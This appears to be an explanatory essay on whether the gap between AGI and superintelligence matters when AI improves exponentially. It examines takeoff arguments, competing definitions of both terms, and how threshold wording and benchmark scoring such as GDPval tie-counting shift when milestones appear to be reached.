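# Whether the Gap Between AGI and Superintelligence Matters When AI Improves Exponentially

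## The claim that superintelligence follows AGI almost at once

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. Researchers disagree about which humans AGI must match. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), puts AGI at the level of the median person. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top experts.

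Some people who follow the field think the difference between AGI and superintelligence hardly matters. They reason that because AI improves exponentially, a vastly superhuman system will follow the first human-level one within months or even days, so anyone who plans for AGI may as well plan for superintelligence.

People who argue about this "gap" use the word for two separate quantities. The distance is the difference in capability between AGI and superintelligence, on some stated scale. The interval is the calendar time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. A rate connects them:

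interval = distance ÷ average rate of progress between the two levels

Suppose AGI and superintelligence are 100 points apart on some scale. If AI gains 10 points a year, it takes ten years to get from one to the other, and if it gains 1,000 points a year, it takes a little over five weeks. The distance is 100 points in both cases. Showing that AI improves quickly therefore helps establish how soon superintelligence would follow AGI, but not whether the two are nearly the same thing.

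### From Good's argument to Bostrom's takeoff

Alan Turing had the basic idea by 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's view that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the best-known mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage and spells out its steps in *The Singularity* (2010), which is also the source of much of the vocabulary below. Good starts from a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design a better machine than any human can. Since humans designed this machine, it can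 design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument sets no timescale, and its steps follow equally well whether each generation takes an afternoon or a decade. It also starts from a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at everything. Such a machine is already a superintelligence on many definitions, so Good was mostly describing what happens once superintelligence exists. Showing that a system that merely matches people would get that far requires a further argument.

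Chalmers divides the progression from human-level AI to superintelligence into stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He gives each transition its own premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. To be cautious, he defines "soon after" as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable and reports that some people would say days, or less, for the final step. Because the time limit is a separate part of each premise, a reader can accept the levels and their order while rejecting the timing.

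One early attempt to add a clock came from the growth of computing speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the idea in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a compact version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Assume that computing speed doubles for every two years of work, as the workers experience time, and that human-level AIs do the work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the next into six months. The total is

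2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and by the end of the fourth year the formula has passed every finite speed. Physics forbids that, as Chalmers points out, and he treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer or the other way round. Still, the sum is a neat case of distance and interval coming apart: an unlimited distance, on the scale of speed, in an interval of four years.

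Other writers gave estimates without a formula. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that the transition from roughly human-level AI to full-blown superintelligence may be very rapid, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Vinge's notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrast a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose exact start and end people might dispute, with a hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors and is over in perhaps less than 100 hours.

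Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the classes he set out there are still a common reference point. According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he asks how long it will take, once a human-level machine exists, for a machine to become radically superintelligent. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classes leave a gap between days and months. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by time because the speed of the transition affects which responses are feasible. The classes don't measure how far apart the two levels of intelligence are.

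He also offered a way to think about the speed itself:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected the effort to grow after AI reaches the human level, at first because success attracts interest and money. Later the system would pass what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its improvement and each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Grace wrote that she did not think the argument held.

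Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a well-known recent version of this claim in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimates that decade of progress as at least a 100,000-fold gain. In his account, AI would then go rapidly from human-level to vastly superhuman. A transition of about a year would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classes, so people who say "almost at once" may mean anything from Vinge's 100 hours to about a year.

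The claim does not require a sudden jump. AISafety.info, a reference site on AI risk, notes that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. It gives the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who predicts a "slow takeoff" and also considers an intelligence explosion very likely. On a smooth curve, AI passes through every level between AGI and superintelligence but may not spend long at any of them.

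### The four premises

To get from "AI is improving fast" to "AGI and superintelligence are one milestone", a person needs four premises:

1. Progress does not stop at the human level.
2. The distance from AGI to superintelligence is small.
3. The rate of progress holds steady or rises after AGI.
4. The resulting interval is too short for anyone to act differently within it.

Premise 1 repeats the opening line of Aschenbrenner's chapter almost word for word. If it is false, superintelligence never comes, so there is no interval to measure.

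Bostrom's 2003 paper has something close to premise 2. He judged that getting from the AI of his day to the human level looked much harder than getting from the human level to superintelligence. This compares difficulty, and an easy stretch could still be long. Anyone defending premise 2 literally has to say on which scale the distance is small.

Premise 3 has a mild form, in which AI keeps improving after AGI at its earlier exponential rate without the AGI's help, and a strong form, in which AGI takes over AI research and the rate increases. Good, Bostrom and Aschenbrenner all expect the strong form, though in different ways. People who appeal to "exponential improvement" often switch between the two forms. The difference is large, because steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in the speed explosion each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

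Premises 2 and 3 can partly stand in for each other. The interval is the distance divided by the rate, so a small distance at an ordinary pace and a vast distance at a very fast pace can both take a few months. In his amplification premise, Chalmers sets superintelligence as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse, and he still finds "within years" reasonable. Someone who doubts premise 2 can therefore keep the short interval by relying more on the strong form of premise 3.

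Chalmers qualifies all his premises with the condition "absent defeaters", which popular versions of the claim tend to drop. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision by humans or the machines that further progress is a bad idea. Disinclination and active prevention are choices, which take time to make and carry out. Premise 4 is about whether the people involved would have that time.

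The first three premises are about machines, while premise 4 is about people and institutions. It sets no fixed length for the gap, because how short is too short depends on who has to act. Six months is a long time for an engineer who can switch off a training run, but a very short time for governments that want to negotiate a treaty. The research organisation Forethought comes close to premise 4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which warns that an intelligence explosion would force the world to handle major challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. But Forethought expects some of those challenges to arrive before any aligned superintelligence (one that reliably acts as people intend) is there to help, and it wants people to prepare for them in advance. It argues that decisions would be hurried,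 which falls short of premise 4's claim that no useful decisions could be made during the gap.

A person could accept the first three premises, agree that the interval will be short, and still think those few months will be the most important in history. The argument therefore needs premise 4 to conclude that planners can ignore the interval.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the gap between AGI and superintelligence is "meaningful", because the word has three senses here. It can mean that there is a real difference in capability, that the gap lasts a measurable amount of time, or that it affects what somebody decides.

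The gap between AGI and superintelligence can be compared to the train journey from London to Edinburgh, which covers about 400 miles and takes a little over four hours on a fast train. The cities are different places however good the trains become, and travelling between them takes a measurable amount of time. Whether the journey gives a passenger any choice depends less on its length than on whether the train stops. If she changes her mind at Peterborough, she cannot get off a non-stop train even though hours of the trip remain, whereas on a stopping service two minutes at York would be enough. If she knows beforehand that the train will not stop, she may decide not to board it, so the journey can affect her decision before it begins.

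Genewein and colleagues picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Such a system would be enormously more capable than an AGI at the level of one median person, even if the two arrived only a week apart. The gap would then be meaningful in capability and measurable in time, but it might not matter for a legislature's decisions, because a week might be too short for the legislature to act.

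A small difference in capability can also matter a great deal to decisions. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superintelligence, uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" mostly interchangeably. The distinction becomes more relevant in the book's takeover scenario, where the AIs start out only slightly smarter than humans, partly to illustrate that an AI need not be superintelligent to cause human extinction. For someone worried about extinction, the weaker AI may be the one to plan around, however soon superintelligence follows.

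Genewein and colleagues think AI progress might keep accelerating over the coming years. People who treat AGI and superintelligence as one milestone believe something similar, but Genewein and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that if AI keeps improving well past the human level, it could be wrong to picture AGI as a single step change. They suggest a series of transformations instead, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

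## What counts as AGI and what counts as superintelligence

AGI and superintelligence have no agreed definitions, so the size of the gap between them depends on how a writer defines each term. Published definitions vary so much that the gap can be almost nothing or as large as the difference between one ordinary person and a whole research field.

### Definitions of AGI

Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI if it performs as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, though not necessarily all. They match this to "Competent AGI", one level of a scale that two of them, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, had earlier helped to create.

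*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks general AI systems by how they compare with people. An Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert AGI the 90th and an Exceptional AGI the 99th. Artificial superintelligence, the level above these, outperforms all humans. A system qualifies for a level if it reaches it on most cognitive tasks. From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

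The comparison group makes a large difference on specialised work. The median adult couldn't begin to prove a theorem in algebraic geometry, but the median among people who can do algebraic geometry at all is a trained mathematician. Genewein and colleagues treat "median human" and "Competent" as the same level, although on tasks like this one they differ by years of training.

"Most tasks" is also imprecise. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the ladder has five levels of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees of generality as well, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

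OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition at their Exceptional level, two levels above Competent. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and economic value.

People can also apply the same definition to the same system and disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes her disagreement with the policy writer Dean Ball over Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic released in late 2025. Ball claimed that it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet do useful things like run a vending machine at a profit.

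AGI can even be defined by revenue instead of ability, so that a system could qualify by earning more without becoming more capable. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre mentions leaked documents which reportedly show that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI.

The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) states that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to consider whether the machines are feasible rather than whether anyone adopts them. This standard is much higher than the median person's level on most cognitive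 tasks, because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machines to be cheaper than human workers.

AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey round, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 but of full automation only by 2098, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is made of tasks. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that the definitions and the way it put the questions may each contribute. The 56 years between these nearly equivalent milestones is longer than most people expect the interval between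 AGI and superintelligence to last.

Aguirre's "full" AGI sets the highest bar for AGI among these definitions. The system must perform "essentially all human cognitive tasks" at or above the level of top experts, learn new skills and apply its abilities to new fields. He stresses that no human has this type of intelligence. To picture it, he suggests combining the ten most capable people one knows of into one person, who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. His weaker grades are "weak" AGI, which performs at the average human level, and "partial" AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy.

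### Definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He does not specify how much "greatly" is or which humans he means. In a survey that *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni did specify which humans, using the wording "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's book also includes a much stronger notion, a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined.

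To reach Morris and colleagues' top level, an AI needs to outperform every human across a wide range of tasks, by any margin. They expect such a system might also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. But their percentile scale ends at 100%, so an AI slightly better than the best person in each field gets the same label as one a million times better.

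Genewein and colleagues wanted superintelligence to be a clear step above that. They require "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". A superintelligence must also beat a group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. It has to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, which means about a year or less. They compare the size of such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

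### What lies between the two levels

The table puts four pairs of definitions side by side, starting with the pair that lies closest together.

| AGI | Superintelligence | What lies between |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human*: essentially all cognitive tasks at or above top expert level | The same chapter's main text: a capability that goes beyond full AGI | Any improvement at all |
| OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues place at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues: better than every human | The top 1% of skilled people |
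| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI, at the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues: better than every human | The upper half of skilled people, including the Expert and Exceptional levels |
| Genewein and colleagues: the median human on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues: better than tens of thousands of experts over ten years, in about a tenth of the time | The upper half of the human range, then everything from the best individual to a whole research field |

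The definition in the top row makes the premise that the distance is small true, but it moves all the difficulty into reaching AGI. An argument that superintelligence would closely follow Aguirre's full AGI therefore doesn't show that it would closely follow an AI that performs like an average office worker.

Aguirre's chapter uses "superintelligence" in two senses. In the main text, it means anything beyond full AGI. In his table of terms, it means a system "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains", which outperforms collective human expertise. At a minimum, he pictures this as a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. A modest upgrade to a full AGI would meet the first definition but not the second.

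Mixing definitions from different writers can reverse the order of the milestones. Suppose AGI means AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence means Morris and colleagues' top level. An AI that beats every human at most cognitive tasks but cannot repair a boiler would then be a superintelligence but not yet an AGI. So would an AI that could do everything but cost more than human workers.

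Researchers classify a system that matches human experts, but does not exceed them, in different ways. Genewein and colleagues remark that if it performed at that level across a broad set of tasks, it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two terms. They draw no finer distinctions because their report does not need them. Morris and colleagues would call much the same system an Expert AGI, and Aguirre would call it a partial AGI. So one person could call a system an early form of superintelligence while another said the same system was not yet full AGI.

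Another choice is whether many copies of an AI count as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, as copies of today's language models do. The low end of their threshold is the work of 10,000 experts over ten years, or 100,000 years of expert work. If an AI performed like one expert and worked at human speed, 100,000 copies could do the same amount of work in one year.

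The copies might still fail the test, because some problems have steps that must be done in order, and the copies would have to coordinate as well as the humans they are compared with. But if an AI is already at expert level, buying more computers may close much of the remaining gap. For an AI at the level of the median person, more copies alone seem less likely to be enough, since 100,000 people with no training in physics could not do the work of a physics department.

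### When people have AI too

All these definitions except the one in dollars compare AI with humans, and what humans can do depends on their tools. A fixed baseline specifies which tools people may use, while a moving baseline includes whatever tools exist at the time, including AI.

Suppose that experts without AI solve 60 problems out of 100, an AI solves 70 alone, and experts using the AI solve 80. The AI is superhuman compared with unaided experts, but it is still behind experts as they now work, with AI. A year later, a better AI solves 85 alone, and experts using it solve 90. The AI has gained 15 points but is still behind, because the experts also improved by using it. An AI can't outperform experts who use it as long as they can add something to its work.

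Morris and colleagues leave open whether AI should be compared with people who use technological aids. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task, and give the example of a self-driving car. A buyer would learn little from comparing the car with someone who drives without any modern safety aids, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. AI Impacts asks about "unaided machines" but puts no such restriction on the human workers. Bostrom's phrase "contemporary humanity" could mean humanity in 2014 or humanity when the AI arrives.

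A moving baseline, taken to the extreme, makes superintelligence impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They therefore give their expert group 2010 technology and a ten-year limit, which they consider too little to build a superintelligence. History offers some support for this, since the best-known general system that AI researchers had built by 2020 was GPT-3, a text generator that often failed at simple arithmetic.

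Nobody can test the fixed baseline directly, because no laboratory could isolate 20,000 experts with the technology of 2010 until the 2030s. For some problems, history may roughly show what a research field achieved in a decade. For others, a judge would have to estimate how the humans would have done.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that builds the moving baseline in, which they call "human obsolescence". An AI would count as a superintelligence once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans:

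score of the AI alone ≈ score of the AI and the humans together

In the example above, the scores are 70 and 80 in the first year and 85 and 90 in the second. The difference is shrinking, but the AI doesn't yet qualify. This definition solves the problem of the receding threshold, because the humans already have the AI as a tool, and the AI reaches the threshold when their help no longer improves the score.

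However, it creates other problems. It could set a far higher bar than the researchers' main one. An AI might outdo every human organisation of 2010 a thousandfold and still fail, because people using it could do slightly better than it could alone. The result also depends on how well people use the AI. If they accept every answer from a mediocre system, they score the same as it does alone, and it passes. A fair test would need people who know when to overrule the AI.

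The name is misleading too. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if humans could no longer add any cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the AI to produce things that humans find useful and worthwhile. They keep their 2010 standard for the rest of their report. The choice matters a great deal for the interval between the two milestones, since a superintelligence by the 2010 standard might arrive years before human help stopped being useful to it.

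### How a weaker AGI lengthens the forecast

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms and argues that people often water down the definition of AGI. She writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will be able to do and when can still appear to disagree sharply about how fast it will improve, because they define AGI differently. Suppose both expect AI to match ordinary skilled adults on most tasks in 2027, top experts on nearly all tasks in 2031, and large expert organisations in 2032, and both call the 2032 system superintelligence. The forecaster who calls the 2027 system AGI reports a takeoff of five years, and the one who waits until 2031 reports a takeoff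 of one year.

The effect also works in reverse, although Cotra does not dwell on it. If AGI is defined very demandingly, superintelligence follows quickly, because an AI that qualifies as AGI has already covered most of the distance. So the claim that superintelligence will come almost immediately after AGI means little unless its author defines AGI. Two forecasts of the interval are comparable only if they define both AGI and superintelligence the same way.

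### One continuum with conventional marks

If the labels are this movable, there may be no natural boundary for them to mark. The clearest theoretical case for that view rests on a measure of general intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of Genewein, published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, meaning every task that a computer program could specify. Simpler tasks count for more:

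score of agent = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the task's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, and each extra bit halves the task's weight.

Suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are ½, ¼ and ⅛. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on them scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525. An agent that earns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.65. Other agents could score between these two, such as 0.53 or 0.64. The formula doesn't refer to humans or jump at the human level, so people choose where on the scale "AGI" and "superintelligence" begin.

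Genewein and colleagues justify their rather coarse definitions by arguing that, on a continuum, nobody needs to state the exact score at which AGI or superintelligence begins, as long as the difference between the two is significant. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, and every real superintelligence would score below it.

Nobody can measure exactly where a system falls on this scale. No program can find K for every task, because there is no general method for proving that a given program is the shortest one that does the task. K also depends on the programming language, so two people could apply the same formula and get different scores. AIXI is incomputable as well, and real systems can only approximate it from below. No one can therefore check whether AGI and superintelligence differ by 0.3 or 0.0003 on this scale, and calling the difference "significant"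 is an assumption.

The weights are also questionable because a task that takes a very long program to specify, such as running a hospital, counts for almost nothing in the score. An enormous improvement at running hospitals might barely change it. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and suggest that it could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make it more relevant, but someone would have to choose the tasks, and the disagreement over AGI began with that choice. A single average also hides uneven progress, because an AI's overall score can rise smoothly while its abilities on particular tasks improve irregularly.

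Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view on practical grounds. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AGI represents no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects, so a company's announcement that it had built one would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. They may be right about the announcement, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence could still be large, even if the point at which a system counts as AGI is a convention.

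In 2026, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compared AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI was far off, its various definitions all pointed in roughly the same direction. Now AI has passed some of those definitions but is well short of others, and because its abilities are so uneven, it may meet them years apart. She thinks superintelligence is also a fuzzy cloud, but still distant enough to be useful as a direction. When people predict when the world will change, she would rather they name the specific milestone they think will change it, such as fully automated AI research.

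In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has proposed one such milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". It is reached once AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Better tools for humans would not raise this threshold, because it isn't measured against human performance. But it does depend on what people have built and connected, whereas Morris and colleagues insist that a definition of AGI should concern only what a system can do. An AI with the skill to maintain a power grid would not count towards Cotra's milestone until it had robots to operate.

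## "At or above" a level versus "above" it

Many definitions of AGI ask for AI that is at or above some human level, while definitions of superintelligence ask for AI that is above one. The main text of Keep the Future Human draws the line this way, at the level of top experts. If AI improves smoothly, the choice between "at or above" and "above" makes no difference to the date a milestone is reached.

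### Why the two dates coincide

The first crossing time of a threshold is the earliest date on which AI's capability satisfies it. Let C(t) be capability at time t, and let L be the level in question. The two wordings give two crossing times:

T₁ = earliest t at which C(t) ≥ L ("at or above")

T₂ = earliest t at which C(t) > L ("above")

Assume that capability rises continuously and never pauses. A continuous curve can't skip L, and a curve that keeps rising equals L at only one moment, t*. At t* the AI is exactly at the level, so T₁ = t*. A millionth of a second later it is above the level, so T₂ is t* as well. (Strictly, there is no first moment at which the AI is above L, just as there is no smallest number greater than 5. T₂ is the limit of those moments, which is t*.)

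If AI gains 10 points a year and reaches level L at noon on a Tuesday, it will be about 0.00002 points above L one minute later. The day it is first "at or above" L is therefore also the day it is first "above" L.

This result holds however slowly an AI improves, even if it gains only one point a century, so it is not evidence that superintelligence will follow AGI quickly.

A margin does separate the dates. If the second threshold is "above L by at least m points", the AI has to gain m more points after it reaches L, which takes m divided by the average rate of progress. At 10 points a year, a margin of 1 point takes a little over five weeks and a margin of 30 points takes three years. Words like "greatly", "much" and "far" stand for a margin, though people who use them rarely give a number. If superintelligence means anything beyond full AGI, the margin is zero and the two could arrive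 on the same day. If it has to be far beyond humans, it would arrive later, but nobody can calculate how much later without choosing m.

### Plateaus and ceilings

The two dates differ if progress stops exactly at L. An AI that reaches the level of top experts and stays there is "at or above" that level from the day it arrives, but it is "above" that level only once progress resumes, which may never happen. A plateau exactly at L would be an odd coincidence unless something held the AI there, such as a training method that could only imitate people.

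People can already perform some tasks perfectly. A careful adult makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses, and two perfect players always draw, so an AI can equal her but never do better. This is a problem for some definitions that cover every task. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence requires machines to beat human workers at all of them, which noughts and crosses alone makes impossible on a literal reading. Survey respondents presumably didn't read it that way, but "at least as well" would have avoided the problem.

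Skill at noughts and crosses can't improve beyond perfect play, but the skill measured by a test may keep rising after the score reaches 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, includes two tests of whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. A successor twice as good would also score 100% on ExploitBench, though its ExploitGym score could still rise. If the best human also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could not show whether either model was level with that person or far ahead.

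One remedy is to measure something that has no ceiling at the human level. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, counts the actions a model takes on each level and compares them with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a score based only on completion would not show how efficiently the model had learned to solve the games. If a person and an AI both finish a game, the AI can still do better by taking fewer actions.

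Even then, people describe the result loosely. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". Beating the baseline on that many levels sounds more like surpassing humans than matching them. The model's overall score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to show how far above the baseline it is.

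How the testers connected the model to the games also mattered more than the choice between "at" and "above". Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls, and 62.7% with the standard software, which treats every company's models alike.

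### "Not worse than humans" and "better than humans"

Measurement error is another reason the two wordings can give different answers. Imagine that 220 clients each receive two reports on the same question, one by an AI and one by a professional. They don't know which is which, and each has to pick the better one. The AI wins 52% of the time. The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate p over n independent comparisons is

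1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.066

so the confidence interval runs from 45.4% to 58.6%. To claim that the AI is better than the professionals, a tester would want the whole interval to lie above 50%, and it doesn't. To claim that the AI is not worse, testers normally allow a tolerance. If they decide in advance to ignore a shortfall of up to 5 points, the interval only has to lie above 45%, and it just does.

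The 220 comparisons therefore support the claim that the AI is not worse, but not the claim that it is better. If its win rate stayed at 52%, it would take about 2,400 comparisons to lift the bottom of the confidence interval above 50%, but only about 200 to lift it above 45%.

The two tests differ only because of the tolerance. Without it, showing that the win rate is at least 50% takes the same evidence as showing that it is more than 50%, much as the two crossing dates coincided on the smooth curve. A tolerance of 5 points is a margin below the level instead of above it, and it also separates the dates. If the win rate rises by one point a month and the testers repeat the study with 220 clients each time, the AI passes the "not worse" test at about 51.6% and the "better" test at about 56.6%, five months later.

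Someone may also use "not worse" more loosely, to mean that a study found no significant difference between an AI and humans. This claim needs hardly any evidence, because almost any AI can meet it if the study is small enough. For example, an AI that wins 3 of 10 comparisons has a confidence interval for its win rate of roughly 2% to 58%. That includes 50%, so the AI counts as "not significantly worse" than humans even though it lost seven times.

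### Ties in GDPval

Real graders also call ties, and how testers count them can move the date of a milestone by months or years. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work, which covers 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a human professional. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt.

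Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, did best at the time. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. That figure combines wins and ties, but the model lost the remaining 52.4% of comparisons, so it lost more often than it won even if none were ties. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons and lost about 26%. It therefore won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least 48% of the comparisons.

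A combined figure between those two can be much harder to interpret. Suppose that graders always call a tie 16% of the time and that the AI's share of wins rises by one point a month:

| Wins | Ties | Losses | What a headline could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 16% | 50% | The AI matches or beats professionals half the time |
| 42% | 16% | 42% | The AI wins as often as it loses |
| 50% | 16% | 34% | The AI beats professionals half the time |

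The wording of the top and bottom rows differs only by "matches or", but the rows are 16 months apart because a tie covers a range of quality, which the AI takes time to cross. Two reports are almost never exactly equal in quality, but a grader calls a tie when she can't see a difference that matters. The wording made no difference on the smooth curve because a tie there was a single point.

In an appendix on speed and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues also use a narrower measure, a win rate defined as how often graders rated a model's work better than the human's. They give 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. If that figure follows their definition, it excludes ties, and comparing it with Claude's 47.6%, which includes them, would understate GPT-5's relative performance.

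*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, applies an "at or above" rule to GDPval tasks. It credits the AI with a task's full dollar value for a win or a tie, and with nothing for a loss, however narrow. A tie on a $400 task therefore earns $400, but would earn nothing under an "above" rule. The judge is another AI model, which agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons the researchers checked, so a fair number of these credits may depend on which judge they used.

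Human experts also disagree. In GDPval, two experts grading the same work agreed about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so an AI can be below the human level on this test and still produce work a client could use.

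The 47.6% may not be statistically distinguishable from 50%. There were 1,980 gradings, nine for each of 220 tasks. If all of them were independent, the margin of error would be 2.2 points, and the interval of 45.4% to 49.8% would lie below 50%. But gradings of the same task are probably similar. If all nine always agreed, there would be only 220 independent results, and the interval would widen to 41.0% to 54.2%, which includes 50%. The correct width is somewhere between those two.

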